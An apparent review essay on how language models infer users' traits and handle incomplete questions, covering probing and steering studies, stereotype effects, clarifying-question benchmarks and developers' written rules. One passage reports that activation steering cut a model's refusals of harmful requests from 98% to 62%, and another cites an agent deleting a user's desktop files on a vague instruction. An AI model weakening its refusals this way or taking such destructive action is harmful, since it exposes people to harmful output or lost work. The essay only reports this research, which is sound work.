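More often, the user needs more detail. "It's 12 °C" is more precise than "yes", and both the visitor from Singapore and the resident of Tromsø can use it. "21 in the United States, 18 in Britain" contains more information than either number alone. Ellinger and Groh did not evaluate answers of the form "either A or B", and their scoring gives a level of detail the same value for every user.

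## Can a model represent who the answer is for?

A calibrated model still needs information about the person asking. Some of it may already be in the conversation, because people reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. Someone who asks about homework and school buses before typing "Is it cold?" is probably a student or a parent. Researchers use the term "user model" for a language model's internal information about the user.

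The claim that a language model has a user model may mean any of three things. The weakest is that researchers can read a user's traits from the model's activations. A stronger one is that those traits change the model's answers. The third, which matters most for incomplete questions, is that the model detects when a relevant trait of the user is unknown, since it could then ask about the trait or state an assumption. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a model could adapt well to every user who mentions a location and still assume that everyone else is American.

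### Reading traits from activations

The first prominent evidence came from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

To build a probe like this, researchers run labelled conversations through the model and record its activations as a list of numbers, h. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

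P(user has the trait) = σ(w·h + b)

is high for users with the trait and low for the rest. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that the language model had a model of the user, and they built a dashboard that shows users this model as they chat.

However, language models wrote these conversations while playing users with assigned traits. A model told to play a teenager may mention school in almost every message, and a probe could then identify the user as a teenager just by detecting the word "school".

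*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much could be predicted from the text alone. Its classifier used only n-grams (short sequences of text) from the same conversations, not the model's activations. It scored between 92% and 98%, and the accuracy of every published reading probe fell within the classifier's 95% confidence interval. The classifier did just as well using only the user's messages.

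To put probe scores in perspective, Garg calculates

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − text-only score) / (highest possible score − text-only score)

If a probe scores 0.96, the text-only classifier scores 0.95 and the highest possible score is 1, the share is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. But if the text-only classifier's true score is 0.97, the share is negative. When the text-only score is this close to the maximum, small measurement errors can change the share substantially.

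The measure works better when the wording reveals little. Garg also examined published probes for whether a statement is true. A text-only classifier trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers was right 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. The probes reached 97%, or 94% of the available headroom, so they had clearly detected something beyond the wording.

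Garg concludes that the published accuracies for user traits can neither establish nor rule out a user model. A model can infer a user's traits only from the conversation, so a simple text-only classifier may succeed on the same text even if the model does represent the user's age. Conversations that reveal less about the user would make a better test. The text-only classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama.

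*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a LessWrong post, covers the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. When a user of a different age took over the conversation, probes typically detected the change within about one turn, or immediately if the text announced it. The same doubt probably applies to this result, because the post appears to use the same role-played conversations.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get around models' safety training. Because nobody knew who the real users were, the researchers asked three models multiple-choice questions about each user's gender, continent, income and ten other attributes, and trained probes to predict the models' own answers. These answers, which they call the model's "beliefs" about the user, may be wrong.

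They also tested probes trained on messages in which the user states a trait. For Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of a perfect 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 may be partly because the target changed from a trait the user stated to one the model inferred. Still, a probe that detects "I am 16" may not be much use for detecting what a model infers about someone who never gives an age.

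Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on random numbers, but that comparison doesn't address Garg's objection. A text-only classifier might also predict many of the models' guesses. Their better evidence comes from changing the activations.

### Changing the traits inside the model

Researchers can test whether a trait affects a model's answers by "steering" the model, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations while it runs:

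h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with a trait, such as the average difference in activations between conversations with men and with women, and α sets the strength of the change. The prompt stays the same, so any difference in the answer comes from changing the activations.

Chen and colleagues used steering to control Llama's internal model of the user. According to the project's web page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the probes that predicted a user trait most accurately were not the best for steering, so the researchers trained a separate set. The pattern that best predicts a trait is therefore not always the one that most influences the answer.

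Holmov and colleagues designed their method for both reading and steering. They gave one copy of a model a conversation and compressed its activations into a "user vector" of 128 numbers. They then inserted this vector into a second copy, which had no other information about the user, and trained the compression so that the second copy would give the same answers about the user as the first.

They then tried to change the model's answers, for example from "male" to "female". In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the user vectors succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary activations and 13% for random directions. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. In Qwen3 8B, random directions succeeded 27% of the time.

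The steering was also imprecise. Changing one attribute in Llama altered the model's answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Steering the model to treat a user as having a low income might therefore also change its answer about her education or politics.

This experiment mostly measured answers to questions about the user, which the method had trained the vectors to control. The vectors' effect on other answers matters more. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which steering changed the main character of a story or the film a model recommended, and they also measured its effect on refusals. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% when the researchers steered its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. Steering its estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

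So something associated with the user's intent affects whether Llama refuses. The "intent" direction could partly represent the request itself, because people with bad intentions tend to make harmful requests. Steering also cannot show how much that information matters in normal use, because the researchers choose how strongly to steer.

### When a hobby counts as evidence of gender

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) varied the conversation instead, to see what models infer without steering. They generated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread. Others matched a stereotype,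 such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

The stereotypes strongly affected probes trained to read the user's group. When users had not stated their race, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

Users could not have discovered this by asking. When a user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question about another trait, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from their own culture after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the story included Korean street food and K-pop. The user had not mentioned any country in the introduction.

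Stating an identity helped, but it didn't always outweigh stereotypes. When white users raised topics associated with another race, the probe for Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the one the user had stated. The same happened with non-binary users. For Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

These probes were trained on explicit introductions. Probes trained that way transferred badly to natural conversations in the study by Holmov and colleagues, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The models' answers are better evidence because they don't depend on a probe. When a user's topics clashed with their stated gender, Gemma mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those topics 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in answers to indirect questions, such as requests for recommendations.

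Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by steering the models towards the identity the user had stated. Afterwards, the models treated that group as the most probable in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. When the steering was too strong, the models answered with only the group's name.

Chen and colleagues, cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues, found that a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it inferred to be men than to users it inferred to be women. A man who discusses clothing design might therefore get a shorter answer if the model infers he is a woman, with no sign of the reason.

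### An individual or a national average?

A user model could describe one person in detail or give little more than an average for her group. "Silicon sampling", in which language models play the respondents in a survey, can show which. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of real people in the European Social Survey, which covers attitudes to subjects such as politics, trust and immigration.

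The study used 42 survey questions and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B received a description of each respondent based on up to 20 facts, including country, age, education, income and political orientation. The models then answered the questions as that person or predicted what the person would say.

Given only age, birth year and gender, Qwen could not rank the countries. The median correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and giving the name alone produced the same correlation. More detail did not consistently improve it.

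Predictions about individuals were far worse. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one was at most 0.028, equivalent to explaining less than 0.1% of the variation between people. The simulated answers varied from person to person, but in a repeated experiment about 95% of that variation was random from run to run.

A simple statistical formula based on five demographic facts reached 0.210, explaining about 4% of the variation. The formula had an advantage because Wang fitted it to the survey's answers, which the models weren't given. Its result still shows that the descriptions contained useful information that the models didn't use.

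Wang concludes that the country's name sets an assumption that details about the person don't change. The assumption wasn't especially accurate either, since averaging a country's neighbours without a language model came much closer to the real national averages than Qwen did.

The result may not hold for larger or newer models, since both of these are small and date from 2024. How the questions presented the answer scale also mattered. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words, Qwen's correlation for individuals rose from 0.010 to 0.079 on a subset of 22 questions, which is still low.

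To answer some incomplete questions, a model only needs to assume a country. For example, everyone in Canada has the same emergency number. But two people in Hong Kong can disagree about whether 12 °C is cold, and a model that represents only what people there usually say cannot determine which of them is asking.

### Can a model register that a trait is unknown?

The study by Neplenbroek and colleagues provides some of the most direct evidence, because its probes could also predict "no information". When users stated no traits and discussed neutral topics, the probes kept predicting "no information" throughout the conversation for OLMo and mostly did so for Llama, but their predictions became more random for Gemma. For Llama and Gemma, the age probes drifted towards "child", although nothing in the conversation suggested that the user was one.

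The OLMo probes may have detected only the absence of a phrase like "I am a 16-year-old", because they learned "no information" from introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions". The result therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the user as unknown.

A steering experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the "no information" direction represents uncertainty about the user. If it did, steering the models towards it after conversations full of stereotypes should have made them rely on the stereotype less. Instead, their answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

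The evidence from the user vectors is inconclusive. The multiple-choice questions used to create them had no "unknown" option, so uncertainty could appear only as probability spread over the other options. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the vectors over all conversations, the result corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence. The models may therefore represent a default user without high confidence, though the researchers suspect that this default partly reflects the conversations they used.

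Other researchers have looked for a signal that the question itself is incomplete. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. Most of the signal came from one neuron in two of the models and from three neurons in the third.

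These figures are much higher than the results of other methods on AmbigQA, perhaps because the test was easier. Each clear question was an ambiguous one with a detail added; for example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The clear questions therefore tended to be longer and to contain more names and dates, so a classifier that only counted words might have done well.

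One neuron could even be enough to measure a question's length, because Zhang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the question. Some neurons in language models have a huge activation at the first token and very little afterwards. If such a neuron has a value of 1,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 125 for a question of 8 tokens and 83 for one of 12. This would also explain why the signal appeared within the first five layers, before the models had done much of their processing.

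Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,000 TriviaQA quiz questions, most of which are clear, and the classifiers labelled at least 88.7% of them correctly. But quiz questions also tend to be long and detailed. A more demanding test would use the questions that AmbigQA's annotators judged clear as originally written.

The researchers also steered the models on ambiguous questions they had previously answered directly. Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B led it to ask for clarification or decline to answer on 52% of the AmbigQA questions. Changing one neuron had the same effect on 18% in Mistral 7B and 13.2% in Gemma 7B. Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer some questions they had declined.

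To find the steering direction, however, Zhang and colleagues compared clear questions with ambiguous ones that a model had declined to answer. The direction could therefore represent a general reluctance to answer. They estimated the risk to clear questions from how often the classifier would flag one by mistake. This estimate does not show how the same steering would change a model's answers to clear questions.

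Detecting ambiguous questions can be useful even if it doesn't show that the model represents the user. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) makes small changes to a question, without paraphrasing it, to find out whether it is ambiguous. One version uses the model's internal activations and another works without them. The paper reports that both kinds of signal separate ambiguous questions from clear ones better than methods based on repeated answers or paraphrases. Asking flagged questions again with additional evidence also made the answers more accurate. But a separate program detects the ambiguity and decides what to do about it.

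### A signal that never reaches the answer

Even if a model has an internal signal that context is missing, that signal might not affect what it writes. In a logic task from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, and the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. Yet a probe of its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

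The information even reached the model's output probabilities. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one about 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher. A signal that context is missing could in principle be lost in the same way. A question such as "Is it cold?" might slightly raise the probability of "Where are you?" but never enough for the model to write it. The experiment concerned logic, so it shows only that this kind of failure can happen. Such a failure would fit the results of Su and Cardie, whose models often labelled questions ambiguous but almost never asked for clarification.

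Alternatively, the signal may be weak from the start. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at identifying information that someone has left out, but do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. A question like "Is it cold?" has no placeholder for the missing location. The paper suggests that attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the input, represents missing information poorly.

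Engineers can represent missing information about a user explicitly, outside the language model. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates a person's values from survey answers and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It uses this uncertainty to choose the next question and decide when to stop asking. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement that the person's full set of answers would have given. The estimates then steer a version of Llama 3 8B, which stays unchanged.

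### What the user has just seen

Other facts about a user are sometimes more useful than age, gender and income. Liberman (2026) described a misunderstanding with Claude Sonnet 5 in *Conversational common ground*, a July post on the linguistics blog Language Log. His app displayed a note that Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, was not available. He asked when that would change, and Claude gave him an answer about the video game *Fable*.

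Linguists use "common ground" to mean the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. Liberman had good reason to think that Anthropic's model was part of it. He had typed his question directly below the note, the release was widely reported, and he had never discussed games with Claude. Once he made the question more specific, he got a relevant answer.

A reader suggested that the note was only part of the app's interface and that Claude never received it. If so, Claude lacked context that Liberman could see on his screen, and even a perfect estimate of his age and education would not have supplied it. Claude could still have mentioned that "Fable" has more than one meaning, but the simplest remedy would have been for the app to include the note in Claude's input.

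### The cost of guessing

A model that infers who the user is may replace a general default with a stereotype. This sometimes improves the answer, because even a weak clue carries some information. But the benefit can be much smaller than it appears, since the model often has to make two uncertain inferences, one from the clue to the user's group and another from the group to what the user wants.

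Suppose that 75% of users who mention clothing design are women, and that 60% of women and 40% of men prefer film A to film B. If the hobby reveals nothing else about their taste, the share of these users who prefer film A is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

A model that guesses that each person in this group is a woman and recommends film A will please 55% of them, barely more than if it chose a film at random. If it treats its guess about gender as certain, it will also overestimate its success rate as 60%. The men in this group do worse than they would with a random choice, because only 40% of them prefer film A.

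A stereotype is also harder to notice than a national default, because someone who gets a film recommendation meant for another kind of person has nothing to compare it with. Experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that she may not get a useful answer if she asks what the model has assumed about her.

Inferring a person's purpose from what she has said is usually safer. If someone has spent ten minutes asking about tomato seedlings and then asks "Is it cold?", she probably wants to know about the seedlings. The model makes one guess instead of two, and its answer can reveal that guess. If she was only planning a walk, "Too cold to plant them out tonight" would show her that the model had misunderstood.

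## When should a model ask, state an assumption or give several answers?

A simple calculation shows when a clarifying question is worth the trouble it causes.

Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −L. The model's best guess is right with probability p, and a question costs k. If the user's reply always leads to a correct answer, then

value of guessing = p − (1 − p)L

value of asking = 1 − k

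Asking is better when 1 − k is greater than p − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

k < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The right side is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between a correct answer and a wrong one. If p is 0.7 and a mistake does no harm beyond the lack of a correct answer (L = 0), the limit is 0.3, so a question is worth asking if its burden is less than three-tenths of the value of a correct answer. With the same p and L = 4, the limit is 1.5.

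When the limit is above 1, asking a question can be better than guessing but still leave the user worse off than giving no answer. With L at 4, for example, a guess is worth −0.5, while a question with a penalty of 1.2 is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The question is better than the guess, but no answer is better than either.

The rule also assumes that the user's reply settles the matter. If it only raises the probability of a correct answer from p to p′ on average, the condition becomes

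k < (p′ − p)(1 + L)

For the woman in Tromsø who wants to know whether an ordinary July day is cold, p′ is hardly higher than p, so even a question with a small cost isn't worth asking. In the earlier mixture of askers from hot and cold places, finding out where someone lives raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.95, so the question is worth asking at any cost below about 0.35, even when L is 0.

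### Four replies at 12 °C

The only drawback of a conditional answer is the time it takes to read, r. If it covers every asker's case, its value is 1 − r, so it is better than a clarifying question whenever reading the extra cases is less trouble than sending another message.

A stated assumption is a guess that the user can correct. If everyone for whom the assumption is wrong notices this and sends a correction, only those people pay k, and the value is

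1 − (1 − p)k − s

where s is the cost of reading the assumption. If only a share n of them notice, the rest suffer the full cost of the mistake:

p + (1 − p)[n(1 − k) − (1 − n)L] − s

Suppose, as before, that "yes" is right for 70% of the people who ask whether 12 °C is cold. The table uses invented penalties of 0.2 when the model asks a question, 0.05 when the user has to read a conditional answer and 0.01 when the user has to read an assumption.

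| Reply | Value if L = 0 | Value if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat "yes" | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Clarifying question | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conditional answer that covers everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stated assumption, everyone notices if it is wrong | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Stated assumption, half notice if it is wrong | 0.81 | 0.21 |

An L of 0 might suit someone choosing a jacket, and an L of 4 someone who could lose a tray of tomato seedlings. The conditional answer comes out best in both cases. Stating an assumption is nearly as good if people pay attention to it, but it becomes risky when a mistake would do a lot of harm. When L is 0, stating an assumption beats asking a clarifying question if at least about 46% of the people the assumption doesn't fit notice the mismatch. When L is 4, about 91% of them must notice it.

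A conditional answer loses its advantage as the number of cases grows. If reading each case subtracts 0.02 from the answer's value, ten cases subtract as much as a clarifying question does, so a model shouldn't answer a request for the emergency number by listing every country's. It also shouldn't delay the answer by asking where the user is, because she may need an ambulance. "In the US, it's 911" is better. A conditional answer also works only if it includes the user's case and she recognises it. If the cases cover only 80% of users and the others give up, the value in the table falls from 0.95 to 0.75, below that of a clarifying question.

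At −30 °C, guessing "yes" is right for perhaps 99% of askers. Even if L is 4, the limit for a question is only 0.05, so the model should just answer.

This only works if the model estimates p reasonably well. A model that assigns 99% to a guess with a 70% chance of being right will set the limit at 0.05 instead of 1.5, and will almost never ask.

### What asking buys

Software tasks are good for measuring the benefit of asking, because automatic tests can show whether the finished code works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of real problems in open-source Python projects and used GPT-4o to reduce each one to a vague summary. Six models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the summary alone, with the summary and an instruction to ask the user questions, and with the full report. GPT-4o also played the user and could see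 the full report.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions, with gains of up to 74% over working from the summary alone. The 74% must be a relative gain, because the best model with questions, Qwen 3 Coder, solved only about 46% of the problems. Asking questions didn't fully make up for the missing details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

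The newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%. It often made up for a vague summary by exploring the code and trying several fixes, so its p was higher before it asked anything. That helps explain why questions added less, but not why it still did so much worse than it did with full reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't prepare models well to use what they learn from users.

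In a second experiment, the models received either a complete report or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. Under the strongest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 3% of the complete reports and failed to ask on 18% of the summaries. Llama failed to ask on only 6% of the summaries but asked questions on 93% of the complete reports.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 tasks are incomplete. At those rates, Sonnet 4 would ask about roughly 8 incomplete tasks and 3 complete ones, while Llama would ask about 9 incomplete tasks and 84 complete ones. Llama would catch slightly more of the incomplete tasks, but it would also ask unnecessary questions about nearly all the complete ones.

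The content of the questions mattered too. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task and got nearly as much information as Qwen, which averaged six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the simulated user didn't know, which incurred k without changing p.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer a question through a series of web searches. The researchers wrote 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguous steps in each. One question begins with an award-winning game from the studio Pathea, which has made two such games. An agent that picks the wrong one can still find a publisher for the next step, so nothing alerts it to the mistake. If the agent asks which game is meant, a simulated user supplies a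 clue, such as the name of the award.

The table gives the average results for nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached.

| What the agent did | Ambiguous steps it passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

These figures are for single steps. The best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered only 43.1% of the whole questions correctly.

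If asking caused the entire difference between the first two rows, p would be 0.565 and p′ would be 0.934. A question would then be worth asking at any cost below 0.37, even if L were 0. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked at steps where it was obvious which fact was missing, and searched longest at steps that were difficult for other reasons.

For a fairer comparison, Tao and colleagues also ran the same questions with a reminder to watch for ambiguity. Across ten models, the reminder raised the share of steps passed from 50.1% to 57.6% and the share of whole questions answered correctly from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the reminder, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

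The reminder didn't make the agents ask at every ambiguous step, so better-placed questions could probably help more. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but 81.0% when the researchers removed the ambiguity.

Neither benchmark measured k, because simulated users don't lose patience or leave. Real users may not value questions as much as these results suggest. In the health study by Sayres and colleagues, for example, the model that asked questions received higher ratings, but participants didn't clearly prefer to use it. k must also vary with the setting. A quick question adds little effort to a long research job, but it can take longer than the answer when someone asks a voice assistant about the weather.

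### Can a stated assumption make an answer worse?

Asking first is especially useful for research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, because a user who gets an unsuitable report has to read it, work out what went wrong and start again.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from the questions in three research benchmarks and scored the resulting reports against the complete questions. They tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. When they removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences together, Tongyi's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.84 to 0.33. For the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. A report could therefore be well sourced and still answer a different question from the one the user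 meant.

One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers left out the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Another question was about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" did not change the score, so a clarifying question about severity would have wasted the user's time.

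When the researchers replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus", DR Tulu's report covered two possible interpretations, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The report was much less useful to someone interested in the original species, as a conditional answer is when it covers the wrong cases.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. The four conditions removed scope, terms, preferences or all three. In three of them, the reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the reports by agents that had missed the gap.

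Wen and colleagues suggest a selection effect. An agent may notice serious gaps but overlook minor ones, where the intended meaning is easy to guess. The reports with stated assumptions would then contain more of the hard cases.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a minor gap normally lowers a report's score by 0.1 and a serious one by 0.5, and that stating an assumption reduces either loss by 0.05. Agents overlook mostly minor gaps (80% of the gaps they miss) and notice mostly serious ones (80% of the gaps they notice). The average losses are

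gap missed: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

assumption stated: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.37

Stating an assumption helps in every single case here, yet the reports that do so appear to lose twice as much.

We can't tell from the real figures whether this happened. The comparison also pools three benchmarks, and when all the details were missing, DR Tulu stated assumptions about four times as often on one of them as on the others. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, researchers would need to have the same agent answer the same question with and without one.

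Even that experiment would not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption if it scored only the first report. If a report opens with "I'm assuming you mean lung patients", a throat surgeon can see the mistake in the first paragraph and correct it, but the statement doesn't make that first report more useful to the surgeon. The benchmark had no user who could make the correction.

### When choosing one meaning is the problem

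The decision rule assumes that there is a correct answer for each user and that the model lacks only some fact about the user. That is true of the question about tomatoes, but some questions contain words whose meaning people reasonably dispute. An employer who asks a model to pick the most "qualified" candidate might care most about productivity, leadership or getting on with the team, and may not have decided which.

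In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that a model can do harm by giving just one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This "ambiguity collapse", as they call it, bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle the term's meaning. Their definition of ambiguity includes vagueness but excludes words that have one clearly correct meaning in context.

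They describe several harms. The employer who gets a single name may never think about what the job requires. She may also mistake the choice for an objective assessment, although the model has in effect applied its own criteria. If other people reuse the model's interpretation, for example as labels in a dataset, it can become the standard one and displace the alternatives.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. They report that the model gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others. A judge would normally compare the possible definitions and explain the choice between them, so that others could criticise it or appeal against it.

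People settle the meaning of disputed words all the time, and the paper gives three reasons for treating models differently:

- So many people bring so many kinds of question to the same models that any habit of interpretation has very wide effects.
- People may be more inclined to treat a polished reply from a model as final, where they would weigh or argue with another person's opinion.
- Institutions usually settle meanings through procedures with named decision-makers, stated reasons and a way to object, and a chatbot offers none of these.

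The argument about scale is the most convincing, because the decision rule covers only one conversation at a time and leaves out effects across many. If one definition of "qualified" suits 70% of employers, it may be a sensible guess for each of them, but a candidate who doesn't fit it could then lose out at one company after another.

The claim about how people treat replies is empirical, and the paper qualifies it with "perhaps". The argument about procedures is strong for courts and content moderation but weaker for everyday advice, because a parent who asks a friend instead of a model whether a film is appropriate for a seven-year-old has no right of appeal either.

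One reply is that an answer often has to settle on one meaning to be useful. An insurer must either pay for the trampoline or refuse, and a list of definitions doesn't decide the claim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation, and object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they describe. So they disagree with this reply mostly about who should choose and whether anyone can see that there was a choice.

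Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also concede that a standard answer is often useful, but they want models to offer alternatives when someone is learning or exploring a subject, or asks for them. They worry, too, about the effect of giving many users the same answer. When they repeatedly asked leading models to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Einstein is a good answer for one pupil, but a teacher might want a class of thirty to write about a wider range of physicists.

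Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts agree, the system applies them. Otherwise, it sends the post to the people who write the policy, because the disagreement suggests that the wording doesn't settle the case. They also suggest a simple control that lets users switch between a best guess and a set of alternatives. This would suit the decision rule well, since users know better than the model how much they are willing to read.

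### Developers' written rules

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI similarly writes in its own summary of the document that models should try to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details.

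These are defaults, and OpenAI lets developers and users override most of the guidelines. The company behind a voice assistant could therefore tell the model never to ask questions, and a user could tell it to stop listing its assumptions.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) applies the same idea to models that act on a user's behalf. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions when appropriate.

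The decision rule supports this emphasis on actions. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the user wants the files deleted, and that deleting them by mistake would do 50 times as much harm as a tidy desktop does good. The expected value of deleting them is 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55, so the model should ask. If it moves the files into a new folder instead, the user can easily undo a mistake, so L, the harm from a mistake, is close to 0. Asking is then worthwhile only if the burden of the question is below about 0.05, and the model can reasonably move the files and say what it did.

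OpenAI's wording leaves the model to judge when a question is "appropriate", and models may not judge this consistently. Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, also uses broad terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a panel of models applied these principles to the same scenarios and often reached different verdicts. A developer who wants more predictable behaviour could give specific instructions for common cases, such as always asking before deleting files and never asking before reporting the temperature.

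## Can models be trained or prompted to handle missing context?

Developers can try to improve how a model handles incomplete questions by changing its prompt or training it further. Prompting is cheaper and takes effect immediately.

### What a prompt can change

A simple approach is to have the model judge whether a question is complete before answering it. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) added the line "Is a follow-up question needed here?" after each request and gave the model worked examples, half of them answered "Yes". They then used the model's probability of "No" to rank requests by how much they needed clarification.

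A random ranking would put a request that benefits from clarification above one that doesn't 50% of the time. This one did so 51% to 55% of the time for factual questions and only 37% of the time for translation. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so current ones may do better.

In *It Depends*, a similar prompt made the newer GPT-4o perform worse. In one of the paper's conversations, the assistant mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" An acceptable reply covers both the helicopter and the owl, acknowledges the uncertainty or asks which one the user means. GPT-4o gave acceptable replies in 81.1% of the English conversations. When the researchers told it to resolve the ambiguity with common sense first and ask only if that failed, the figure fell to 44.5%. About half the time, the model explained one possibility and ignored the other.

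Prompts can easily make a model ask more clarifying questions, but not necessarily when they are needed. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested two prompts with Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables. When told to ask first, the model asked a clarifying question every time, and its answers got worse. When allowed to choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

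Prompting a model to ask first works better when every question is missing context. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which accuracy was 49.1% with an ask-first prompt and 33.2% without one.

Another option is to rewrite the question to include the missing detail. When Zhang and Choi did this, GPT-3's accuracy on factual questions rose from 51.8% to 62.0%, and it rose to 61.8% when the model got the detail as a reply to a clarifying question. These figures give more weight to the meanings people most often had in mind. When every meaning counted equally, rewriting raised accuracy from 22.7% to 41.2%. The larger gain suggests that the original answers mostly suited people who had the most common meaning in mind.

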